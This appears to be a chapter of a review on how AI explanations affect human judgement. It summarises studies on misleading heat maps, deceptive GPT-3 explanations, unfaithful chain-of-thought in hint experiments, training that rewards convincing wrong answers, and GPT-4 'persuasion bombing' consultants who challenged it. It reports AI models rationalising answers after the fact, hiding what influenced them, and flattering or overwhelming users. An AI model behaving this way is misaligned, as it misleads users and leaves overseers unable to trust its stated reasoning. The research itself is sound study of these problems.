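People can also learn false rules about how an AI system works. Baer and colleagues studied this in a task where prior knowledge was useless. They showed 200 people jagged lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. In one short stretch of each line, a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B, while the rest of the line was random. A heat map highlighted the stretch that supposedly decided the class. For some participants the highlight covered exactly the right stretch, and for others Baer and colleagues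 had shifted it so that it covered only part of that stretch.

Participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's classification after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap between heat map and true stretch | AI's classification predicted correctly | Participants who named the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
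| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Participants' predictions were significantly worse at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Their sense of understanding fell less than their performance. At 70% overlap, they predicted little better than chance, yet 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at 100% overlap.

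Even with a perfectly placed heat map, 31 of 51 participants named a false rule, such as the overall trend of the line. The heat map showed them where to look but not what to look for, and many guessed wrong. Of the 23 participants who predicted the AI correctly in at least 16 of 20 tests, 12 named the true rule, nine named a false one and two named none. Baer and colleagues point out that those nine may have known the pattern but struggled to put it into words. If they did believe a false rule, their success would have given them little reason to doubt it.

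Everyone in this experiment saw a heat map, so the results do not show whether a misplaced one is worse than none. The misplaced heat map may have drawn people's attention to the wrong part of the line, or it may just have failed to help.

### Persuasive reasons for false claims

The outcome can reveal that an AI's answer was wrong, but only if the user learns of it. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) gave 162 people classification tasks in which they could not easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. The supposed AI system chose its answers at random and was wrong half the time. Some participants also saw explanations designed to justify whatever answer the system had given. Compared with participants who saw only the answers, they changed their own answers to match the system's more often, were more confident and trusted the system more.

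Readers of news headlines are often in the same position, because they cannot check most headlines themselves. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label, such as "This is false", and the other saw a label with an explanation by GPT-3, beginning "This is false because". Some of the feedback was honest, and the rest was deceptive, presenting a false headline as true or a true one as false.

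The coefficients in Danry and colleagues' regression give these average ratings:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Deceptive labels misled people more than the explanations did. Compared with an honest label, a deceptive one made false headlines 0.71 points more believable and true headlines 1.01 points less believable. Adding an explanation to a deceptive label shifted both ratings by another quarter of a point, enough to make people rate false headlines as more believable than true ones. Honest explanations had a smaller effect, improving ratings by 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 points for true ones.

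Danry and colleagues also found that people revised their ratings by 0.68 points on average after a deceptive explanation and by 0.39 points after an honest one. They take this as evidence that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. However, some of the difference could arise because someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison either.

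In a parallel experiment, 610 other people rated trivia statements, and deceptive explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the labels. Deceptive labels alone shifted these ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points, which may have left less for explanations to change. It is therefore unclear how far the main result applies to other kinds of claims. GPT-3 is also an old model, and Danry and colleagues selected its most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so the results are a poor guide to how persuasive a typical explanation from a current chatbot would be.

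### When people notice a bad argument

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid: the reason given could be true even if the label was wrong. Suppose a false headline announces that a city has banned wood stoves. The explanation "This is true because wood smoke pollutes the air" is invalid, because smoke does that whether or not there is a ban. "This is true because a new bylaw prohibits all wood stoves" is a valid argument, but its premise is false.

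Deceptive feedback increased belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less when its argument was invalid. Some participants apparently noticed that the reason did not support the claim. When the feedback cast doubt on a true headline, whether the argument was valid made no significant difference.

Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This could help with the claim about wood smoke but not with the one about the bylaw, where the logic is valid and the reader has to check whether the bylaw exists. A beginner who reads that no other mushroom is as orange as a chanterelle has the same problem, because they can't tell that the claim is false without knowing about other orange mushrooms.

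Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking, in which the tempting answers are wrong, were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback, with or without explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines after deceptive explanations. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a cause. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

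### How long the effects last

None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, so at most minutes passed between a wrong explanation and a test of what someone had learned from it. Spitzer and colleagues tested participants immediately after removing the AI, in a session that took about 15 minutes on average. Danry and colleagues recorded revised ratings soon after participants saw the feedback. At the end, they told participants that some of the feedback had been deceptive, but did not measure whether this changed anyone's mind.

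Older psychological research suggests the effects may last longer. Spitzer and colleagues cite studies in which misinformation continued to influence people's reasoning after a correction, and Danry and colleagues cite evidence that people believe false claims more after seeing them repeatedly. A person who uses the same AI system every day could see the same false reason many times. But people may soon forget a few sentences about architecture from an online experiment. People who work without AI may also meet cases that contradict a false rule, though they would have to learn the right answer to notice.

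Participants in the architecture experiment saw either only correct explanations or only incorrect ones, whereas real users see a mixture. Correct explanations might undo the misconceptions that incorrect ones cause, or they might make users trust the incorrect ones more. Spitzer and colleagues call for experiments with different mixtures, longer periods of use and attempts to correct the wrong ideas people have learned.

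Such experiments would also need better test cases. Someone who believes that only chanterelles are orange will still identify most chanterelles correctly, so an ordinary test could miss the false belief. A test weeks later that included jack-o'-lantern mushrooms, which are also orange, would reveal it.

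## Why wrong answers come with explanations that feel right

If someone asks a language model, in four separate conversations, to argue for answers A, B, C and D to the same multiple-choice question, it will usually write four fluent arguments, although only one answer is right. It can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer that it chose itself. An argument for a wrong answer must contain an untrue premise or a bad step somewhere, but the reader has to find it without any sign in the surrounding prose.

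### Justifying an answer after the fact

A language model writes its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model writes the answer first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. The model is then continuing a text that reads "The answer is C because", and in human writing an argument for C usually follows those words. Researchers call this post-hoc rationalisation, which means giving reasons after the fact for a decision that something else may have caused.

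A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can influence the answer, but the model can also start from an answer and write steps that lead to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" in the prompt. The model's written working included an intermediate value of 0.8 and ended at 4, as if the model had calculated the answer. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had started from the hinted 4 and produced 0.8 because that value led to 4. The paper also describes models that make a mistake in their written steps and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction.

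A stated reason is usually hard to prove false because nobody knows the real one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, got around this by planting the reason themselves. They asked three models for lists in which one item nearly always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were absurd, such as hatred of humans, and others were plausible, such as pseudo-scientific groups having misused Einstein's name. Afterwards, they asked the model why the item was missing.

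| Model | Lists that kept the item (absurd / plausible reason) | Explanations that gave the planted reason (absurd / plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without the planted sentence, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the sentence caused most of the omissions. Yet the models' explanations for the omissions were often respectable editorial principles, such as covering diverse fields. A user who asked why Einstein was missing would probably have found that answer satisfactory.

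The rates for plausible reasons may be too low, because Hao and colleagues appear to have asked the follow-up question every time, even when the item was still on the list. If all of DeepSeek-R1's admissions came from lists that lacked the item, it gave the plausible reason in about 63% of those cases rather than 35%. The same correction raises its rate for absurd reasons only to about 7%.

A system that continues a conversation with the kind of reason people usually give would produce the same replies, so these results do not show that the models meant to deceive anyone. In a small comparison, Hao and colleagues put the instruction in the user's message instead, and the models correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. The experiment shows that models can give false reasons for their answers, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because real users do not edit reasoning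 traces.

### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many faithfulness tests use hints in the prompt. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

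In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Across 498 questions and five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each trace openly relied on the hint.

| Hint | Traces that acknowledged it |
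|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags give this option as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had no clear relationship with the rate. In the remaining 3,115 cases, a reader of the trace would have seen reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but not what had led the model to it. The models were least likely to acknowledge the two hints that users often mention in ordinary conversation, an expert's opinion and the model's own earlier answer.

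The final answers mentioned the hint even less often than the traces did. Young searched both for keywords such as "professor" and found them in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but final answers may also omit it because they are shorter and tidier. People who read only the final answer would rarely learn about the hint.

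The rates depend on how researchers define acknowledgement. Young also tried a second method, which accepted many traces as soon as they mentioned the hint in recognisable words, and got an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with this method but 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the answer depended on the hint. Many traces apparently mentioned the professor and then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

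Models without reasoning traces seem to do worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared reasoning models with seven ordinary ones. The ordinary models rarely mentioned the cues that researchers had planted in their prompts. The reasoning models mentioned them more often, although the rate varied greatly by type of cue.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A doctor who explains a diagnosis by the patient's symptoms, without mentioning that a colleague suggested it, may still be giving real reasons. In tests of three small models, they replaced each trace that didn't mention a hint with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, which shows that those traces had influenced the answers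 even though they omitted the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. With 16 traces and the professor hint, the chance reached almost 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in data tags or visual marks, generating more traces hardly raised the chance. They interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that single traces leave things out for brevity.

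However, a user normally sees only one trace. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentions it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, but nine in ten users would still see a trace that doesn't. A trace that omits the hint can be partly faithful, as Zaman and Srivastava point out, but it is little help to a user trying to catch a mistake that the hint caused.

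Planted hints also differ from most causes of mistakes in everyday use. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for natural causes by editing prompts from real conversations. In one conversation, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9.

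The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the two inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged, it made the error in only one of 30, so the original, misleading names had caused the mistake. An explanation that identified those names as the cause would have let a reader predict that renaming the inputs would fix the error. Karvonen and colleagues judge explanations by whether they support such predictions.

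They then tested whether software that reads a model's internal activity could identify the missing causes. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the three tools tested improved on the predictions it made from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning traces in ordinary conversations, where nobody had planted a hint.

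### How training can reward convincing text

Developers usually train chatbots partly on human approval. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, a second model called a reward model learns to predict what raters prefer, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. In the usual formula, r is the score that the reward model gives an answer:

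probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This formula has no term for accuracy, which counts only if it affects which answer the raters choose. Suppose raters see 100 pairs, each with a right answer in plain language and a wrong answer with a more convincing explanation. They notice the mistake in 40 pairs and choose the right answer, but choose the wrong one in the other 60. The formula then scores the right answer about 0.41 lower than the wrong one, so training pushes the chatbot towards the wrong answer. If the raters had noticed the mistake in more than half of the pairs, training would have favoured the right answer.

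The risk is therefore greatest for questions whose answers raters find hard to check. In mathematics and programming, developers can reduce it by rewarding answers that pass an automatic test, but testing the final answer does not show whether the explanation is faithful.

The evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports that methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics did so by having them give a lot of information, and that the same methods made their claims less accurate. That study explicitly aimed to make chatbots persuasive, whereas a rater who compares chatbot answers is supposed to reward good ones.

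A preference for short answers could also reward omissions. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, unfaithful responses tended to be shorter than faithful ones. A rater who always chose the shorter response would have picked the unfaithful one 69% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. Raters do not judge by length alone, but a preference for brevity could lead them to favour unfaithful explanations without noticing that something was missing.

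### When users challenge the answer

A user who doubts an explanation often asks the chatbot to justify it. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study in which Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues had management consultants at Boston Consulting Group use GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 244 consultants took part. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts from 72 who had tried to check GPT-4's suggestions.

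When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 often responded with more arguments for it. At first, it added statistics and other supporting information. If a consultant persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but still supported the same conclusion. After further challenges, the replies combined claims about credibility, logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and convince them to override their own expert judgement.

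A chatbot can agree with its user in tone while leaving its recommendation unchanged, so this need not conflict with the evidence that chatbots tend to agree with their users. In one of Walsh's examples, GPT-4's reply to the consultant included the sentence "You are correct in your assessment". A consultant who reads that may feel that GPT-4 has taken the objection into account.

The way people phrase their challenges may contribute. "Why do you recommend this brand?" is a request for reasons in favour of the brand, and a model that can justify any answer will supply them. In a critical note on the study, Downes (2026) similarly argues that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. A question such as "Which figures would have to be wrong for another brand to come out ahead?" at least gives the consultant something to look up outside the chat.

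Downes also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer. Newer models may respond differently, and if the case had no correct answer, defending the recommendation vigorously was not necessarily a mistake. Walsh describes GPT-4's tactics in detail but does not count how many consultants dropped a correct objection because of them. The study is evidence that asking a chatbot to defend its answer is a poor way to check it, but it is weaker evidence that the defence usually succeeds.

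### Why readers feel they understand

Most people believe they understand how a zip works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it in 2002 by asking people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write a detailed step-by-step explanation of how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps that people had not noticed.

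Readers of an AI explanation can easily fall for the same illusion, because they seldom have to explain anything themselves. They can follow each sentence and mistake that for understanding how the system reached its answer. Michael Chromik and colleagues tested this in 2021 by showing people with no technical background SHAP scores for individual predictions. The participants felt they understood less once the researchers examined their understanding.

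Xuan, Small and colleagues point out in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that the same participants also drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions. A loan officer would make this mistake if they saw that income counted heavily for one applicant and concluded that it counts heavily for everyone.

Xuan and colleagues studied such mistakes in an experiment with 200 people. They used two models simple enough to inspect completely, so the explanations were certain to be faithful. Participants judged two statements about each explanation, one about something it showed and one about something it left open, which they should have recognised as unknown.

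One type of explanation describes the smallest change that would reverse a decision, such as "The bank would have approved the loan if your income had been €200 higher." This explanation does not show whether income was the most important factor. The applicant may have been close to the limit because of a large debt, which mattered much more but would have needed a bigger change to reverse the decision.

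People best understood what an explanation showed when it ranked the inputs by importance or pictured where the model's decision changes. But they were also more likely to read information into these two types that wasn't there. Those who did so were more confident in their judgement than those who recognised the explanations' limits. Easy explanations may confuse people less often, making them less likely to ask what is missing.

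Baer and colleagues' experiment with the jagged lines fits this pattern. Many participants felt they understood the AI even when a misplaced heat map left the group little better than chance at predicting it.

### Empty explanations and long ones

Some explanations contain no information. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. In one version, the person added "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. This worked about as well as a real reason when the person had a few pages to copy, but no better than giving no reason when they had a large stack. People seem to have considered the reason only when agreeing would mean a long wait.

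Malin Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to software in 2019. Thirty people used a program that recommended meals and saw either no explanation, a real one or an empty one. People reported about as much trust with the empty explanations as with the real ones. The group was small, and the stakes were closer to those of a request for a few copies than to those of a medical decision. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which users rated empty explanations as just as satisfying as ones they could act on.

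Lukassen and colleagues also ran their own experiment on forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Readers estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Information shown with the forecast | Estimates in the right range | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Input data only | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| Plus SHAP scores and the model's past accuracy | 41.7% | 3.81 |
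| Plus a narrative explanation | 39.2% | 3.92 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Most of the rise in confidence came with the extra numbers, and the further increase from the narrative was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with empty explanations, Lukassen and colleagues concluded that text raised confidence regardless of its content. In another test, narratives made readers worse at flagging forecasts for unusual inputs, apparently because the text made strange data seem normal.

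However, all these tests used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The results are a reason to repeat the experiment with people, and a warning to companies that use one language model to check another's work.

Longer explanations can have a similar effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be right, and found that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People also tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. They may take length as a sign of more work, which it often is when a person writes the explanation, but a language model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

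### Confidence without accuracy in the puzzle experiment

In the first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer before its explanation, and the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

The written explanations were fluent whether or not they were right. Cohen and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the best option for each puzzle and explain its logic in three or four lines. It solved 10 of 16 puzzles, and participants saw its reasoning unedited for both right and wrong answers. In the other half of the experiment, the answers and heat maps came from a different model.

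The most informative cases are the 206 in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. In the 108 cases where the AI was right, participants had the right answer in 70 after seeing the AI's answer and in 67 after seeing the explanation. In the 98 cases where the AI was wrong, they had the right answer in 33 both before and after seeing the explanation. On balance, reading the explanation for a wrong answer made participants neither more nor less likely to accept it.

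Confidence still matters because it was related to whether participants switched to an AI answer that conflicted with their own. They switched 81.8% of the time when their confidence in their first answer was 1 out of 5, compared with 35.9% when it was 5. If explanations make people more confident in wrong answers, those people may be harder to correct later, but Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

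The sample was also very small, with 27 master's students from science and technology backgrounds. Cohen and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many participants they needed, and they advise caution about the effects they did not find. The margin of error is wide enough that explanations could have helped noticeably more with wrong answers than with right ones, or noticeably less. Abstract shapes may also be a poor match for explanations in words. When the same team used law school questions, which are themselves verbal, a language model's explanations did make people more accurate.

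## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help, but in one of them people would have done better by accepting every AI answer without reading the explanation. The task was to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. With an AI system that explained its answers, they were right 74.6% of the time, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

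Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same problem in the other studies they compared. When an AI is far more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers raises their accuracy, so these experiments cannot show whether explanations help people catch mistakes. In other experiments too, the AI alone often does better than the human and AI together, and sometimes the human alone does. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked at 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

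### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

For a fairer test, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants labeled beer and book reviews as positive or negative and answered questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. They could earn a bonus, but not by simply accepting all the AI's answers.

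The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, so it had more help than a group shown only the answer. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlights on influential words for the reviews and short written arguments based on a test preparation book for the LSAT questions. The book explained only the right options, so one of the researchers made up a supporting argument for each wrong one.

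In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence score and 88% when they also saw explanatory highlights. The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

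On the book reviews, however, explanations raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. Participants in this task were also the most likely to report that they had ignored the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes the compatible prediction that explanations will be particularly useful when people and the AI are good at different cases and people have to learn which to rely on.

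### Right and wrong answers from a chatbot

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with chatbot-style text in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The response included an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

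| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They wrote 32 questions from two children's books of odd facts and kept the 12 that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test answered correctly. Many participants would therefore have given Theta's wrong answer without help. The table's high rates are a poor guide to how often people accept a chatbot's mistakes in general, but the differences between the rows still show the effects of explanations and links.

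Without links, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between these increases. When Theta was wrong, explanations also raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7 and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. In ordinary use, some of those questions might have exposed the mistake.

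A newer experiment with a more accurate AI gave similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1. For 75% of the listings, this advice matched what three car experts had decided in advance. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

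Explanations raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a significant increase. The share of wrong advice that people overruled went from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. The formula for the accuracy of a person plus an AI gives the combined result:

- without explanations: 0.75 × 69.9% + 0.25 × 40.0% = 62.4%
- with explanations: 0.75 × 74.6% + 0.25 × 37.7% = 65.4%

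This three-point gain was statistically significant, but it came from participants accepting more correct advice, not from catching more of the AI's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues found no significant evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Across all groups, participants overruled the advice in 30.5% of cases. They overruled correct advice in 20.8% of cases and corrected a mistake in only 9.7%. A buyer who always followed GPT-5.1 would have been right 75% of the time. An explanation could therefore raise participants' accuracy just by making them follow the advice more often.

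### Sources and contradictions

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links were the only addition that helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When a response had no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. When a response had both links and an explanation, acceptance of wrong answers was 76.9%, so the explanation undid most of that reduction.

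However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. Even those who clicked accepted nearly two in three wrong answers. The researchers had taken the sources from the search engine Perplexity and found them to be real and relevant. Worse sources might have helped less or misled people.

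Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make the answer seem complete without making it easier to judge.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted those answers. Theta, for example, wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at around 213 million and South America's at around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

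For comparison, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers that came without any explanation, averaged over responses with and without links, so a contradictory explanation was only slightly safer than none. The result comes from three questions, and Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so something else about those questions could have made people suspicious. If the effect is real, chatbots that write more consistent explanations will give users fewer of these clues, even when the answer is wrong.

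### More persuasive explanations

If explanations raise acceptance by persuading people, more persuasive ones should raise it further. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read short profiles and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a certain amount. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

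People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with predictions alone. Persuasive explanations had a slightly smaller effect, which was not statistically significant, and extremely persuasive ones had even less effect. Marusich and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would follow the AI more often as the explanations became more persuasive. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and the researchers suspect that people did not find them convincing. These explanations also slowed people down.

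None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy (p = 0.44). In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of right ones, and in some groups more. Explanations did better in the studies of factual questions and used cars, where acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

The researchers also counted how many people were more accurate than the AI advising them. About 30% of those who saw only predictions did, as did 31% of those who saw neutral explanations, compared with 22.5% and 23.8% in the two persuasive conditions. With only 80 people in each condition, these differences could easily be due to chance.

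### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

People depend most on an explanation when they can't work out the answer themselves. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the language of an explanation but could rarely solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

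The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation.

Palod and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half of the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

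wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

In the answer-only condition, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers (60.9% × 46.7 ÷ 53.3). The other rows use the same calculation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
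| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, and these differ from the calculated ones by less than two points.

The table does not support the sharp contrast in the abstract, which describes reasoning traces and one-sided explanations as "persuasive but not informative" and two-sided explanations as the only kind that really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Traces raised the acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. Even one-sided explanations widened the gap between the acceptance of right and wrong answers.

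Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% when people saw only the answer. All four kinds of explanation reduced it, and two-sided explanations reduced it most, to 40.9%. The researchers attribute the higher rate for bare answers to people's inability to judge them without more information.

Two-sided explanations were the only kind that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers. Whether this makes them better than traces depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the rates in the table, they would judge 73% of its answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations, which would lead them to reject more right answers. Two-sided explanations would still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right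 one.

All of these comparisons are very uncertain. Each condition had only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 14 percentage points either way. The apparent drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations, from 53% to 47%, is well within that margin. The true margin is probably wider, because the same person made several of the judgements.

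An earlier result also gives reason for caution about two-sided explanations. Bansal and colleagues highlighted the evidence for both possible labels of a review and found no significant difference in accuracy compared with highlighting only the evidence for the AI's choice. In another version, the second set of highlights appeared only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in the unsure cases, as the researchers had hoped. But doubting an answer helps only if the person can then find a better one, and people were no more accurate overall.

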